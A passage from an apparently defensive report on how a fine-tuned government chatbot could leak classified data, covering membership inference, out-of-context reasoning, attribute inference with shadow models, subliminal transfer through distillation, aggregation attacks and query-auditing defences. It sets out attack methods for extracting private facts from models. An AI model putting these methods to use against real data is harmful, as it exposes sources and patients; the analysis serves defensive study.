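The attacker can also use the base model as a reference, because it has not seen the fine-tuning data. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) used it to attack adapters, assuming that the attacker had the weights. They stopped training after three passes through the data to limit overfitting. For a version of Llama 2 trained on 8,000 medical exam questions, their best attack reached an AUC of 0.689 without the base model and 0.775 with it. After ten passes, the best AUCs approached 1.0. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter during training, lowered the AUC by up to 0.154 while the model's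 performance stayed fairly stable.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports that training all the weights leaves a much stronger trace than training an adapter. Its attack uses only the tokens in a record that the fine-tuned model does not rank first. Training gradients are largest on these tokens, so the correct token may have become more likely even though the model still ranks another first. The attack compares the correct tokens' log-probabilities with those under the base model, then divides the sum of the increases by the sum of the decreases. It runs each model once per record and requires no further training.

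The table shows the share of training passages that the attack detected after fine-tuning on news articles:

| Model | False-positive rate | All weights trained | Adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 1% | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 1% | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 1% | 99.0% | 17.6% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.1% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 0.1% | 96.1% | 1.1% |
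| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.1% | 98.1% | 4.3% |

An adapter reduced the attack to little better than chance on the smallest model but protected the larger ones less well. Ilić and colleagues tried only one adapter configuration, so others may leak more or less. Training for only one pass is not a dependable defence either. In a smaller experiment on GPT-2 XL with all weights trained, the attack detected 54.1% of training records after one pass and 90.2% after three, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

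Fine-tuning also improves predictions on texts the model has not seen, which weakens the comparison with the base model. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, measured this on a model fine-tuned on educational texts. The average loss per token fell by 0.393 on members and by 0.331 on non-members. The largest improvements came from vocabulary common to the whole dataset, so they could not be used to tell members from non-members. Headings and office jargon in the ministry's reports would have the same effect.

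Chen and colleagues' attack slides short windows of various sizes along the record. Each window counts as a vote for or against membership, depending on which model has the lower loss there, so a single large improvement cannot dominate the result as it can an average. Across eleven datasets, the attack had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier method. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 14.6% of members instead of 5.2%.

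These attacks all need token probabilities or the weights, which an ordinary user of a text-only system does not have.

### The dispute over benchmarks

Some of the high scores reported for attacks on pretrained models are misleading. Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers often used documents from before a model's cutoff date as members and later documents as non-members. An attack can do well on such a benchmark just by recognising dates. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) also notes that small differences in how researchers collect the two groups can reveal membership, and that groups that match on average may still differ in their unusual records.

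*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) demonstrated the problem on WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia texts. A simple classifier that used only the words in each document, without querying a language model, reached an AUC of 0.97. *FiMMIA* (2025) also reports severe differences between members and non-members in most of the recent text and image benchmarks it examined.

A fairer test draws both groups, the records used in training and those left out, from the same collection. One such benchmark uses the official training and test portions of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and existing attacks often did little better than guessing on it. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction from Large Language Models*, note that critics found this benchmark artificial because it deliberately makes the groups similar. A real attacker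 would use dates and topics, but those clues do not come from the model. If the site's owners know that the ministry trained on reports from 2024, they have reason to suspect that a draft dated 2024 was included, whether or not they can query the model.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) raises a stronger objection, that an attack's false-positive rate can't be known without comparable records that were definitely not in the training set. An outsider with a single suspicious document usually has no such records. This is a serious problem for someone trying to prove in court that a company used their work, but a security service may be satisfied with weaker evidence.

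The planted memo avoids the objection. The site's owners could write 1,000 versions with small random differences and show the employee one chosen at random. The other 999 would serve as the missing comparison records, as substitute names do in the test for a memorized name.

The dispute does not undermine the main results on fine-tuning. Ran, Ilić, Chen and their colleagues trained the models themselves and compared training texts with held-out texts from the same datasets, so they knew which records the models were trained on. However, a high score on a benchmark split by date does not show that a commercial model has leaked its training data.

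### Detection without extraction

A model's outputs can show that it trained on a document even if the model can't reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 records that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training set, and 713 of them were. None was practical to extract, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. So even if the ministry finds that nobody can extract the report on the site, an attacker might still be able to detect that the model trained on it.

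In a test by Al Sahili and colleagues, membership scores barely helped to extract particular documents. They took 1,000 passages that each occurred only once in the Pile, gave a model the first half of each, generated 20 possible continuations, and used various scores to choose among them. Picking the continuation with the highest probability under the model gave the right answer 50.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the best membership score. The passages came from a benchmark designed to be fairly easy, so the success rate would probably be lower elsewhere.

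The membership scores were more useful for checking whether the chosen extraction was correct. The model's probability distinguished correct from incorrect extractions with an AUC of 0.826, and the best membership score raised this to 0.879. That score compares how likely the continuation is with and without the true beginning of the passage.

Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned adapters for two small models on emails from the energy company Enron. Given the text before a phone number, the models correctly completed 33.5% and 44.8% of the numbers from target emails that appeared once in the training set. The emails have long been public, so the base models may already have seen some of them. More important for a permanent secret, the models' probabilities separated correct numbers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.906 and 0.913. An attacker who can see token probabilities therefore has a good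 way to tell a source's real name from an invented one without an elaborate membership test.

### Exposed records behind a low average

Maricato studied what an attacker can learn from generated text alone. On the Pile benchmark, sampling from the models added no significant information about membership, on average, to what a classifier could already tell from the documents' words. But some individual documents did leak. Maricato took 500 training documents that contained an email address or phone number, gave a model the text just before it, and generated 32 continuations for each. For 83 of the documents, the model produced the exact address or number, and did not produce it when given an unrelated prompt.

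The unrelated prompt rules out addresses that the model writes regardless of context, but not those it can infer from a name in the preceding text, so some of the 83 may be good guesses. The model also reproduced 9.5% of phone numbers under the same test, and guessing is a less convincing explanation for those.

Knolle and colleagues attacked medical models with LiRA and found a similar pattern. Across seven datasets, the average results were close to guessing, but detection was nearly perfect for a few patients. "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning," Knolle said in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. Larger models exposed more patients. In a collection of skin images, the share of patients with an individual AUC of at least 0.95 rose from none in the smallest model to about one in ten in the largest.

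These were not language models, so the proportions may not apply to the ministry, but the method of finding exposed records would. For each dataset, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models, each on a random half or so of the patients. They then compared how the models treated every record when it was in their training data and when it was not. The ministry could do the same with its 5,000 reports, but it would then have 200 more sets of weights to guard or destroy, each trained on about half of its secrets.

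## Facts the training data imply but never state

An attacker who recovered every word of the 5,000 reports would still have to work out the source's workplace from the three clues in them. As an invented example, suppose the city has 1,000 workplaces, of which one in ten has the right shift pattern, one in 20 has the right view from its canteen and one in 50 announced a promotion like the colleague's that month. Each clue alone leaves between 20 and 100 candidates, so a reviewer who reads the reports one at a time has no reason to withhold any of them. But if the clues are independent, a workplace has a one in 10,000 chance of fitting all three by accident, so the real one is probably the only match.

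Even if a fourth report did name the workplace, deleting that sentence would not protect the secret, because the three clues would remain.

People often treat three kinds of disclosure as one:

- The model repeats a stored fact. The source's name is in the reports, and the model writes it out.
- An attacker infers a fact about one record. The attacker knows part of a report and uses the model's probabilities to work out another part, or to learn that the ministry trained on the report at all. The model never has to write the answer.
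- The model infers a pattern that no record states. The workplace follows only from several reports together.

To keep the workplace out of the model, somebody would have to notice before training that the clues fit together.

### Connecting the dots

A model that named the workplace without any hint in the prompt would have worked it out from its training data, which is called out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) describes a deductive and an inductive form. In the deductive form, a model combines facts it already knows, for example to say who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. In the inductive form, it infers something that underlies many separate training examples.

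Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran the founding experiments on the inductive form, with Evans as a co-author. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on five tasks, and GPT-4 on four of them:

| Task | Training examples | Hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions between a numbered city and other places | Which city it is | Named the city in 56% of answers |
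| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased each coin is | Probabilities pointed to the right one of two biases in 22 of 24 models |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name | The function, such as x + 14 | Defined most simple functions, struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two functions with no names | Which two of five functions | Better than the baseline, but poor |
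| Parity | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones are odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the right value an average probability of 80% |

In the city task, the researchers replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with labels such as "City 50337". Most training examples gave the distance or compass direction between one of these and a known city at least 2,000 km away. A distance of 16,900 km from Sydney puts City 50337 on a large circle. A second distance usually narrows this to two points, and a third shows which is correct. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to every distance, so the model had to combine many examples to locate the city accurately.

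After one pass through 25,225 examples, about 5,000 per city, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time, not counting refusals. It assigned the right local dish an average probability of 57% when the four wrong options came from nearby countries. GPT-4 did much better. No training example had linked a city's number to a name, a country or a dish, so GPT-3.5 must have connected the location with what it already knew.

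The researchers then put up to 200 of the same examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model without the fine-tuning, and did not let it reason in writing. It did no better than the baseline on the cities, coins and parity tasks. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably learned the hidden fact during training, rather than recalling a few examples and working it out when asked.

The 56% comes from large, famous cities, which the researchers chose because GPT-3.5 had trouble with lesser-known ones. It could tell Paris from London but struggled to tell Paris from a small French town. When the hidden city was Ankara, it answered Istanbul, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities in the training data. The prompt also told the model that each number stood for a real city. The ministry's model would not be told this, and it would have three clues instead of 5,000, although Treutlein and colleagues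 did not look for the smallest number that would work. Since GPT-3.5 did better with famous places, a source in a country's central bank is probably at more risk than one in an obscure workshop.

### When models fail to combine facts

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found almost the opposite. They trained models on the birth years of invented people and on statements relating those people, such as that two were born in the same year, then asked questions that required combining two of these facts. Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, learned the separate facts but did little better than guessing on the questions. When asked whether two people shared a birth year, it was right 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Placing the two facts side by side in the training text raised its accuracy by at most two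 points. When the facts were in the prompt instead, its accuracy on the six main tasks ranged from 84.7% to 100%.

A likely reason for the difference is that training rewards better prediction. A model that has worked out which city is City 50337 can predict every later distance better, so training pushes it towards the answer. Working out that two invented people share a birth year does not help it predict any other sentence in the data. The ministry's three clues are more like the birth-year case, since knowing the workplace would help the model predict only a few sentences. Evidence of the collection programme appears in several hundred reports, which makes it more like the city case.

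*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) is less reassuring for the ministry. The researchers fine-tuned four models on invented marriages and birthplaces, then asked where a person's spouse was born. The models did well when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, even though they knew both facts and had trained on hundreds of such questions with answers. An ordinary user of the ministry's model can ask it to reason step by step.

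The models could also combine facts without writing out their reasoning if one of the facts came from their general training. A model fine-tuned on the fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. A model trained on the ministry's reports might combine private facts with public knowledge in the same way. If one report says that the canteen overlooks a particular lighthouse, the model may already know which building stands opposite the lighthouse, and could then work out where the canteen is.

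Newer models are better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning, at least when they know the facts from general training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 46%, or 60% when meaningless filler text was added to give it more room for computation. The newest inductive studies on Evans's reading list are from 2025, and the city results come from models several generations old. It would be unwise to treat 56% as a ceiling, given the progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro.

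An attacker might also start with the clues and ask the model which person they fit. This is close to abduction, inferring the most plausible explanation for an observation. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots. One always answers in German, one gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and one uses words that begin with vowels. They then put sample replies in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model its name. GPT-4o could identify the German speaker but struggled with the other two. Seeing the vowel chatbot's replies even made it less likely to give the right name than seeing no replies at all. A counterintelligence officer could describe a canteen and a shift pattern to the ministry's model and ask which source fits. The answer would be unreliable, but the officer could check it against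 other evidence.

If the ministry suspects that certain reports give the workplace away, it can put them in one prompt and ask the model to name the workplace. Hu's results suggest that this is more likely than fine-tuning to reveal the workplace when the reports contain a few separate clues. But the city task suggests that a prompt could miss a pattern spread over hundreds of reports that fine-tuning would reveal. The ministry would also need to know that the model had inferred the workplace before it could train the model to withhold it.

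### A patient's other conditions

*Fragments to Facts* (Rosenblatt, Han and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who knows a few of a patient's conditions, perhaps from social media, and wants to learn others that are in the patient's record itself. The attacker does not need the record's wording or the order in which the conditions appear.

The researchers fine-tuned models to summarise conversations between doctors and patients, using 948 for training. Software picked out the medical terms in each conversation. The attack puts the known terms in a prompt, adds that the patient's summary also includes a candidate term, and reads the probability the model gives to the candidate. For example, given anxiety disorder, arthritis, migraines and a nerve condition of the foot, the attack correctly inferred that a patient's record also mentioned hypothyroidism.

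A high probability alone would prove little, because some conditions often occur together. Rosenblatt and colleagues give the example of Jane Doe, who has osteoarthritis. If people with osteoarthritis are more likely to smoke, a model may connect her with smoking without having seen her record. The attack therefore uses a shadow model, fine-tuned on similar records that do not include the patient's, and calculates:

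ratio = P(candidate | known terms, target model) / P(candidate | known terms, shadow model)

In an invented example, the target model gives smoking a probability of 4% and the shadow model gives it 3.8%. The ratio is about 1.05, which is what an ordinary medical correlation would produce. If the target model gives a rare nerve disorder 0.2% and the shadow model gives it 0.01%, the ratio is 20, and the target model has probably learned something from its own records. A second version of the attack, PRISM, also uses the average probability from three general models that trained on neither set of records, which provides a separate estimate of how strongly the terms are associated in general.

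The table shows the share of true terms that each version found in a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters:

| Terms tested | Ratio, 2% false positives | Ratio, 5% | PRISM, 2% | PRISM, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.3% | 10.6% | 4.4% | 11.5% |
| Found once in the training data | 17.5% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Found more than once | 2.5% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 13.5% |

Most terms went undetected. The ratio's best overall result was on Qwen 2, where it detected 9.5% of terms at a false-positive rate of 2%, so a flag multiplied the odds that a term was in the record by less than five. For terms that occurred only once, 47% of the total, a flag multiplied the odds by almost nine. A permanent secret is more likely to resemble these rare terms than the common ones. The attack was weaker on legal documents, and models trained with adapters leaked somewhat less than fully fine-tuned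 ones.

The figures may overstate how well the attack links a term to a particular patient. The false candidates came from notes outside the training set, so a model that had only learned a rare term, and not whose notes it appeared in, might give it a high ratio for any patient. In a model fine-tuned for one pass, replacing three quarters of the known terms with wrong ones lowered PRISM's AUC only from 0.68 to 0.65. If the attack depended mainly on the link to the patient, the wrong terms should have lowered the AUC more. Learning that a rare term occurs somewhere in an archive can still be damaging, as it would be for the ministry's watched site.

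### Inferences anyone could draw

A defender of the ministry's plan could object that an inference from public knowledge is not a leak. If anyone with a medical textbook could guess that Jane Doe smokes, a model that makes the same guess has disclosed nothing from her file. The objection is right about Jane Doe, and the shadow model provides a way to test it for other records. If the shadow model, which never trained on a given record, gives the same answer with the same confidence, the answer did not come from that record.

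For the workplace, though, it matters which reports the comparison model leaves out. If it leaves out only the canteen report, the shift pattern and the promotion still narrow 1,000 workplaces to about three. The ministry could repeat this comparison for each report and conclude that none of them reveals much. Only a model trained on none of the reports about the source would show that the archive had narrowed the list from 1,000 to one. To build that model, the ministry would have to know which reports relate to him, including those that do not name him.

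Some information counts as secret even if a model works it out from public facts alone. The Atomic Energy Act, as worded, makes a correct weapon design Restricted Data wherever it came from, for instance. A model could therefore produce restricted information without leaking any of its training data, and removing secret files from its fine-tuning data would not prevent this.

### Traits that pass through numbers

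The ministry might also have its model write training examples for a second, unclassified model. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. A careful clerk could check the examples for secrets, but experiments on subliminal learning suggest that this may not be enough.

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which a prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers keep only the numbers and fine-tune a student model on them. The student sometimes answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

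Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student had to share a base model for a preference to pass between them. A preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for instance. Their explanation is that if both models start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves its weights toward the teacher's. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that preferences can sometimes pass without a shared base. In small models with the same base, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in a control group, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students did so, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

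The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it usually faded when the test prompt differed from the fine-tuning prompt. They found no effect when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, although Tang and colleagues did find one. The signal can also be imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

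A source's name is a specific fact that the student could not guess, unlike a general tendency such as a fondness for cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether a student can learn such facts. They taught a teacher model an arbitrary mathematical function, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, after removing digits and words connected with the task. When the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, it accounted for 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula fitted to the real data. When it trained on the text alone, it learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about the function.

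In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) tested memorized facts more directly. In one experiment, a small teacher network memorized a set of points, each randomly assigned one of three labels. A student network then trained on the probabilities the teacher gave each label for 60% of the points. It labeled about half of the remaining points correctly, compared with about 30% for a student trained on the labels alone. Since the labels were random, the extra information must have come from what the teacher had memorized. In some other settings, students recovered every label they had not seen.

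These experiments show that a teacher's probabilities can carry arbitrary information about data the student never sees, though none of them moved a person's name from one language model to another through ordinary text. Checking the text is therefore not enough if the student also receives the probabilities. A ministry that distils its model should pass on only the text and start the student from a different base model. It would still have to check the text for clues like the canteen.

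## Harmless answers that add up to a secret

The ministry's fourth secret, the collection programme, is visible only in several hundred reports taken together. The model might learn the pattern during training, but even if it doesn't, a user can ask about dates, places and subjects one at a time and find the pattern in the answers. Combining individually harmless pieces of information into something secret is called aggregation.

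A filter that checks each answer separately would let them all through. Step-by-step controls address this kind of leak least, according to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI systems that carry out tasks for a user.

### Classification by compilation

Under American secrecy rules, an agency may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that no single item reveals and that would itself qualify for secrecy. The quoted wording comes from NASA's version of the rule, *Compilation* (2013), in the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US Navy has told the officials who write its classification guides to consider using such a rule because of the volume of data the Navy stores and transmits.

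*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a handbook chapter based on a 1992 article, argues that classifying a compilation of unclassified items is usually futile. If anyone can get the items, an adversary can collect them and produce the same compilation. The chapter prefers what it calls the keystone principle, which the Department of Energy applies to nuclear secrets. Under this principle, when secret information is divided into parts, at least one part must stay classified so that the others don't reveal the whole. The chapter also cites the puzzle of how to classify a list of 23 missile silo locations, or of 499, if the location of one silo is unclassified and a list of all 500 is secret.

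However, the chapter is wrong to argue that because releasing one unclassified item does zero damage, releasing any number of them also does zero damage. For example, someone could disguise a secret message written as digits by adding a random digit to each one and keeping only the last digit of each sum. Neither the list of random digits nor the list of results reveals anything alone, but anyone who has both can subtract the first from the second and read the message. The keystone principle still holds here, because keeping either list secret protects the message. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about chains of AI agents, where limiting what each agent's output reveals is not enough to limit what the whole chain reveals.

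Several hundred reports from the collection programme show the same pattern, so withholding one of them, or ten, would change little. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar problem with shipping and production records, which were trivial individually but together revealed important totals. Its 1959 guidance was to classify enough of the individual records that nobody could assemble a revealing number from the rest. For the ministry, that could mean identifying the programme's reports and leaving most of them out of the training data.

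### The mosaic theory and its critics

In court, the argument that harmless facts can add up to a secret is known as the mosaic theory. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), an American appeals court compared foreign intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic" from thousands of innocuous pieces. Agencies use the theory to refuse freedom-of-information requests, arguing that a harmless-looking document may contain the information an adversary lacks.

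Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, accepts that harmless facts can become significant in combination, but points out that the theory is usually used as an argument rather than a description. David Pozen's 2005 Yale Law Journal note found the theory essentially valid but criticised agencies for applying it in ways that nobody could disprove. Almost any document might complete some mosaic, and if only the agency knows the other pieces, a judge cannot test the claim. Pozen wanted courts to examine such claims more closely. The same criticism applies to chatbots, because one that refused every answer that might contribute to some secret would refuse nearly everything.

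Separate pieces of information sometimes do fit together. *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk* (Rollings and Oard, 2025) describes a message that William Cockell sent to Colin Powell in 1987. The government released it twice, with different passages blacked out. One copy shows that a blacked-out remark led to a discussion of restructuring Egypt's debt. The other hides the reference to Egypt but shows a question about whether the American aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean were nuclear. In 1984 the Washington Post had reported that Egypt had let a nuclear-powered US Navy ship through the Suez Canal for the first time. Together, the three texts suggest that the United States was considering debt relief as a way to get more such ships through the canal.

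A reviewer can avoid this mistake by checking how colleagues redacted the same document before. This is harder for a chatbot because it decides what to leave out separately in each conversation, so two users may receive different redactions of the same report.

### How few answers it takes

If each yes-or-no answer halves the number of candidates, ten answers single out one person among 1,024, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In general, singling out one of N takes log₂ N answers, rounded up, which is 13 for the ministry's 5,000 reports and 33 for everyone on Earth. The answers have to be independent. Asking whether someone is over 50 and then whether they have grown-up children narrows the group less, because the first answer largely predicts the second.

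Ordinary facts are often more informative than a yes or no. Latanya Sweeney found that a postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes a researcher who posts a masked acceptance email from a conference, mentions that it is a first paper, and elsewhere praises the food near campus. The platform shows the city, and the conference publishes its list of papers and authors.

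Connecting such facts used to take an investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used a language model with web search to do it. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, summarised their posts, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The model named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 each. In a larger test that matched forum accounts to LinkedIn profiles, their method found 45.1% of the matches with 99% of its identifications correct, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of an older statistical method. People who advertise their identity are probably easier to find than people who hide it, so these results may overstate the risk to a careful source. But the ministry can no longer assume that connecting the facts would take too much effort for anyone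 to try.

Totals can also expose individual records. Operators of statistical databases often refuse questions about small groups, because, as *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* (2026) notes, such answers make it easy to deduce the few entries involved. Differencing gets around that rule with two large groups. In an invented example, a user asks how many of an embassy's 214 reports mention a naval yard, and the answer is 37. The user then asks the same about the 213 reports other than the one filed on 9 May, and the answer is 36. The report of 9 May therefore mentions a naval yard. If xᵢ is 1 when report i mentions the yard and 0 when it does not, and q(S) is the total for a set of reports S, then

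q(S) − q(S without i) = xᵢ

Rounding or adding noise to the totals stops this simple subtraction. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved how much noise it takes to stop more elaborate versions. Their database is a list of n zeros and ones, x₁ to xₙ. The attacker may ask for the total over any subset S, and the system returns an answer r(S) that is off by at most E:

|r(S) − Σᵢ∈S xᵢ| ≤ E

Suppose the attacker asks for the total of every subset, and each answer is within E of the true total. If the attacker then picks any list of zeros and ones whose totals are also within E of the answers, it differs from the real list in at most 4E places. This is because the two lists' totals over the records that are 1 in the real list and 0 in the attacker's differ by exactly the number of such records. Both totals are within E of the same answer, so they differ by at most 2E, and there are at most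 2E such records. The same holds for the records that are 0 in the real list and 1 in the attacker's. For 5,000 records and an error of up to 25, the attacker would get at least 98% of them right.

Asking about every subset of 5,000 records would take 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ questions, so this version is only of theoretical interest. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that if the error is much smaller than √n, about n(log n)² randomly chosen subsets are enough, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find a nearly correct list in a practical amount of time. An attacker can therefore rebuild almost the whole database if the system gives too many answers too accurately. To prevent this, the operator has to give fewer answers or less accurate ones, which is why differential privacy works with a total budget for disclosure.

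### Questions to the ministry's chatbot

Suppose the ministry's programme collects information on undersea cables in six ports. A user asks the chatbot how many reports each port's office filed about cables in each month of last year, which makes 72 questions. From January to August, every answer is zero or one. For September, every answer is between eight and twelve. No answer mentions a programme, but together the answers reveal its subject, its targets and the month it began.

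In 1978, an American court accepted a similar argument about dates. It let the National Security Council withhold a chronological list of its policy memoranda, including the unclassified titles, because the list would show foreign analysts which events the government reacted to and when. The court did not rule out a later request for the unclassified titles in scrambled order.

The comparison with a database is weaker for a model that has only trained on the reports, because it has no table to count from and may make up a plausible number when asked for one. Dinur and Nissim's efficient attack would need totals over random subsets of the 5,000 reports with errors well below √5,000, or about 71. No user could describe such a subset to a chatbot. The theorem would apply more directly if the ministry gave the chatbot a search tool that counts documents.

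Noise alone is limited protection. If each answer to a yes-or-no question is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 101 answers is right about 98% of the time. A model's errors are not independent, though, because they all come from the same weights. If the errors in k answers each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² × (1/k + (1 − 1/k) × ρ)

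With ρ = 0.3, averaging 1,000 answers helps about as much as averaging three independent ones. Rephrasing one question a thousand times is therefore a poor attack, and it won't correct for a false belief in the model. Asking about many different reports works better, since the errors are likely to be less correlated.

Membership inference gives some evidence of how weak signals add up. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) tested an open model with 2.8 billion parameters after further training on scientific papers, computer code or Wikipedia articles. On single paragraphs, the attack was only slightly better than guessing, with AUCs between 0.56 and 0.59. On collections of 500 documents, the AUC was 0.885 for code and at least 0.997 for the other two. The attacker must already have the texts, so the attack does not directly expose the programme, but several hundred reports are enough to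 make a weak signal in each one clear in aggregate.

Some wrong answers need not stop an attacker. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar proved in 2007 that an attacker who asks for suitable random weighted totals can rebuild a database even if almost 24% of the answers are arbitrarily wrong, as long as the rest are accurate. A chatbot may well get a larger share wrong. But the user asking about cables does not need the whole database, and would still see the jump in September if a dozen of the 72 answers were wrong at random.

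### Limits, audits and refusals

The simplest defence is to limit the number of questions each user can ask. But 13 good answers can single out a report and 72 can reveal the programme, so a limit strict enough to prevent this would make the chatbot nearly useless for a day's work. The limit also fails if users collude, because eight colleagues could ask nine questions each and pool the 72 answers.

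The US Army had this problem in *Taylor v. Department of the Army*. A reporter had requested readiness ratings for all 168 of the Army's major combat units. Under Army regulations, a single unit's rating was unclassified, but the Army argued that the full set was secret. The trial judge ordered the ratings released, noting that different people could request one unit's rating each. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt early, and in 1982 an appeals court ruled for the Army. But right after first refusing the reporter, the Army had changed its regulation to classify each unit's rating. This protects the full set much more reliably than watching for colluding requesters.

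Query auditing goes further than counting questions by recording past answers and refusing a new one if the combination would reveal a protected fact. To stop employees from pooling their answers, the ministry could keep one record for its entire staff, but then an employee might be refused a harmless answer because of what other employees had asked. The record also leaves out what users have learned elsewhere. For example, a record of everything the government had released about the 1987 message would not have included the Washington Post's article on the canal.

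Refusals can also give information away. In another invented example, the system has told a user that the highest payment among three sources, A, B and C, was $5,000. The user now asks for the highest payment between A and B. If it is also $5,000, the system can say so without exposing C. If it is lower, an answer would reveal that C received the $5,000, so the system refuses. But the user knows this rule, so the refusal reveals the same thing. In 2005, Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim proposed that the system decide whether to refuse using only the questions and earlier answers, not the true answer to the new question. The user could then have predicted the refusal, so it reveals nothing new. However, the system must also refuse when the true answer would have been harmless.

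Language models could perhaps judge risky combinations more flexibly. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, divided invented data among several AI agents, so that one might know which customer bought which medical device and another might know the customers' names. An attacking model received a correct plan for combining their answers. The researchers compared defences in 119 scenarios, each with a sensitive version and a harmless one. In the table, the first figure is the share of sensitive versions in which the attacker failed, and the second is the share of harmless versions in which the questioner got the right answer:

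| What the defending agents used | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning about their own data | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Also a list of sensitive combinations and past questions | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Also an estimate of what the questioner knows | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| The list and pooled histories, with any agent able to block | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

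The list and the history helped GPT-5 considerably, but they barely helped the other two models until those models also had to estimate what the attacker knew. Newer models may well do better. But even in the best result in the table, the attacker succeeded at least partly in about one case in 30, and the experiment did not test attackers who divide their questions among several accounts. All the strong defences also relied on a list of the combinations to protect. To use such a defence, the ministry would have to recognise the collection programme as a secret and describe it to the chatbot so that the chatbot could conceal it.

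The company that supplies an attacker's own model might refuse to help combine the answers. Lermen and colleagues doubt this would work, because their method consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which all look like ordinary use.

In August 2026 the US Air Force asked vendors for AI-assisted tools to manage classification and declassification, according to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*. Rollings and Oard's experiments come close to testing whether such tools could spot harmless facts that together reveal a secret. The experiments used 4,000 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph. For each question, nine paragraphs stood for public knowledge and a tenth for a document under review. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time from the tenth paragraph and checked whether a model could still answer the question.

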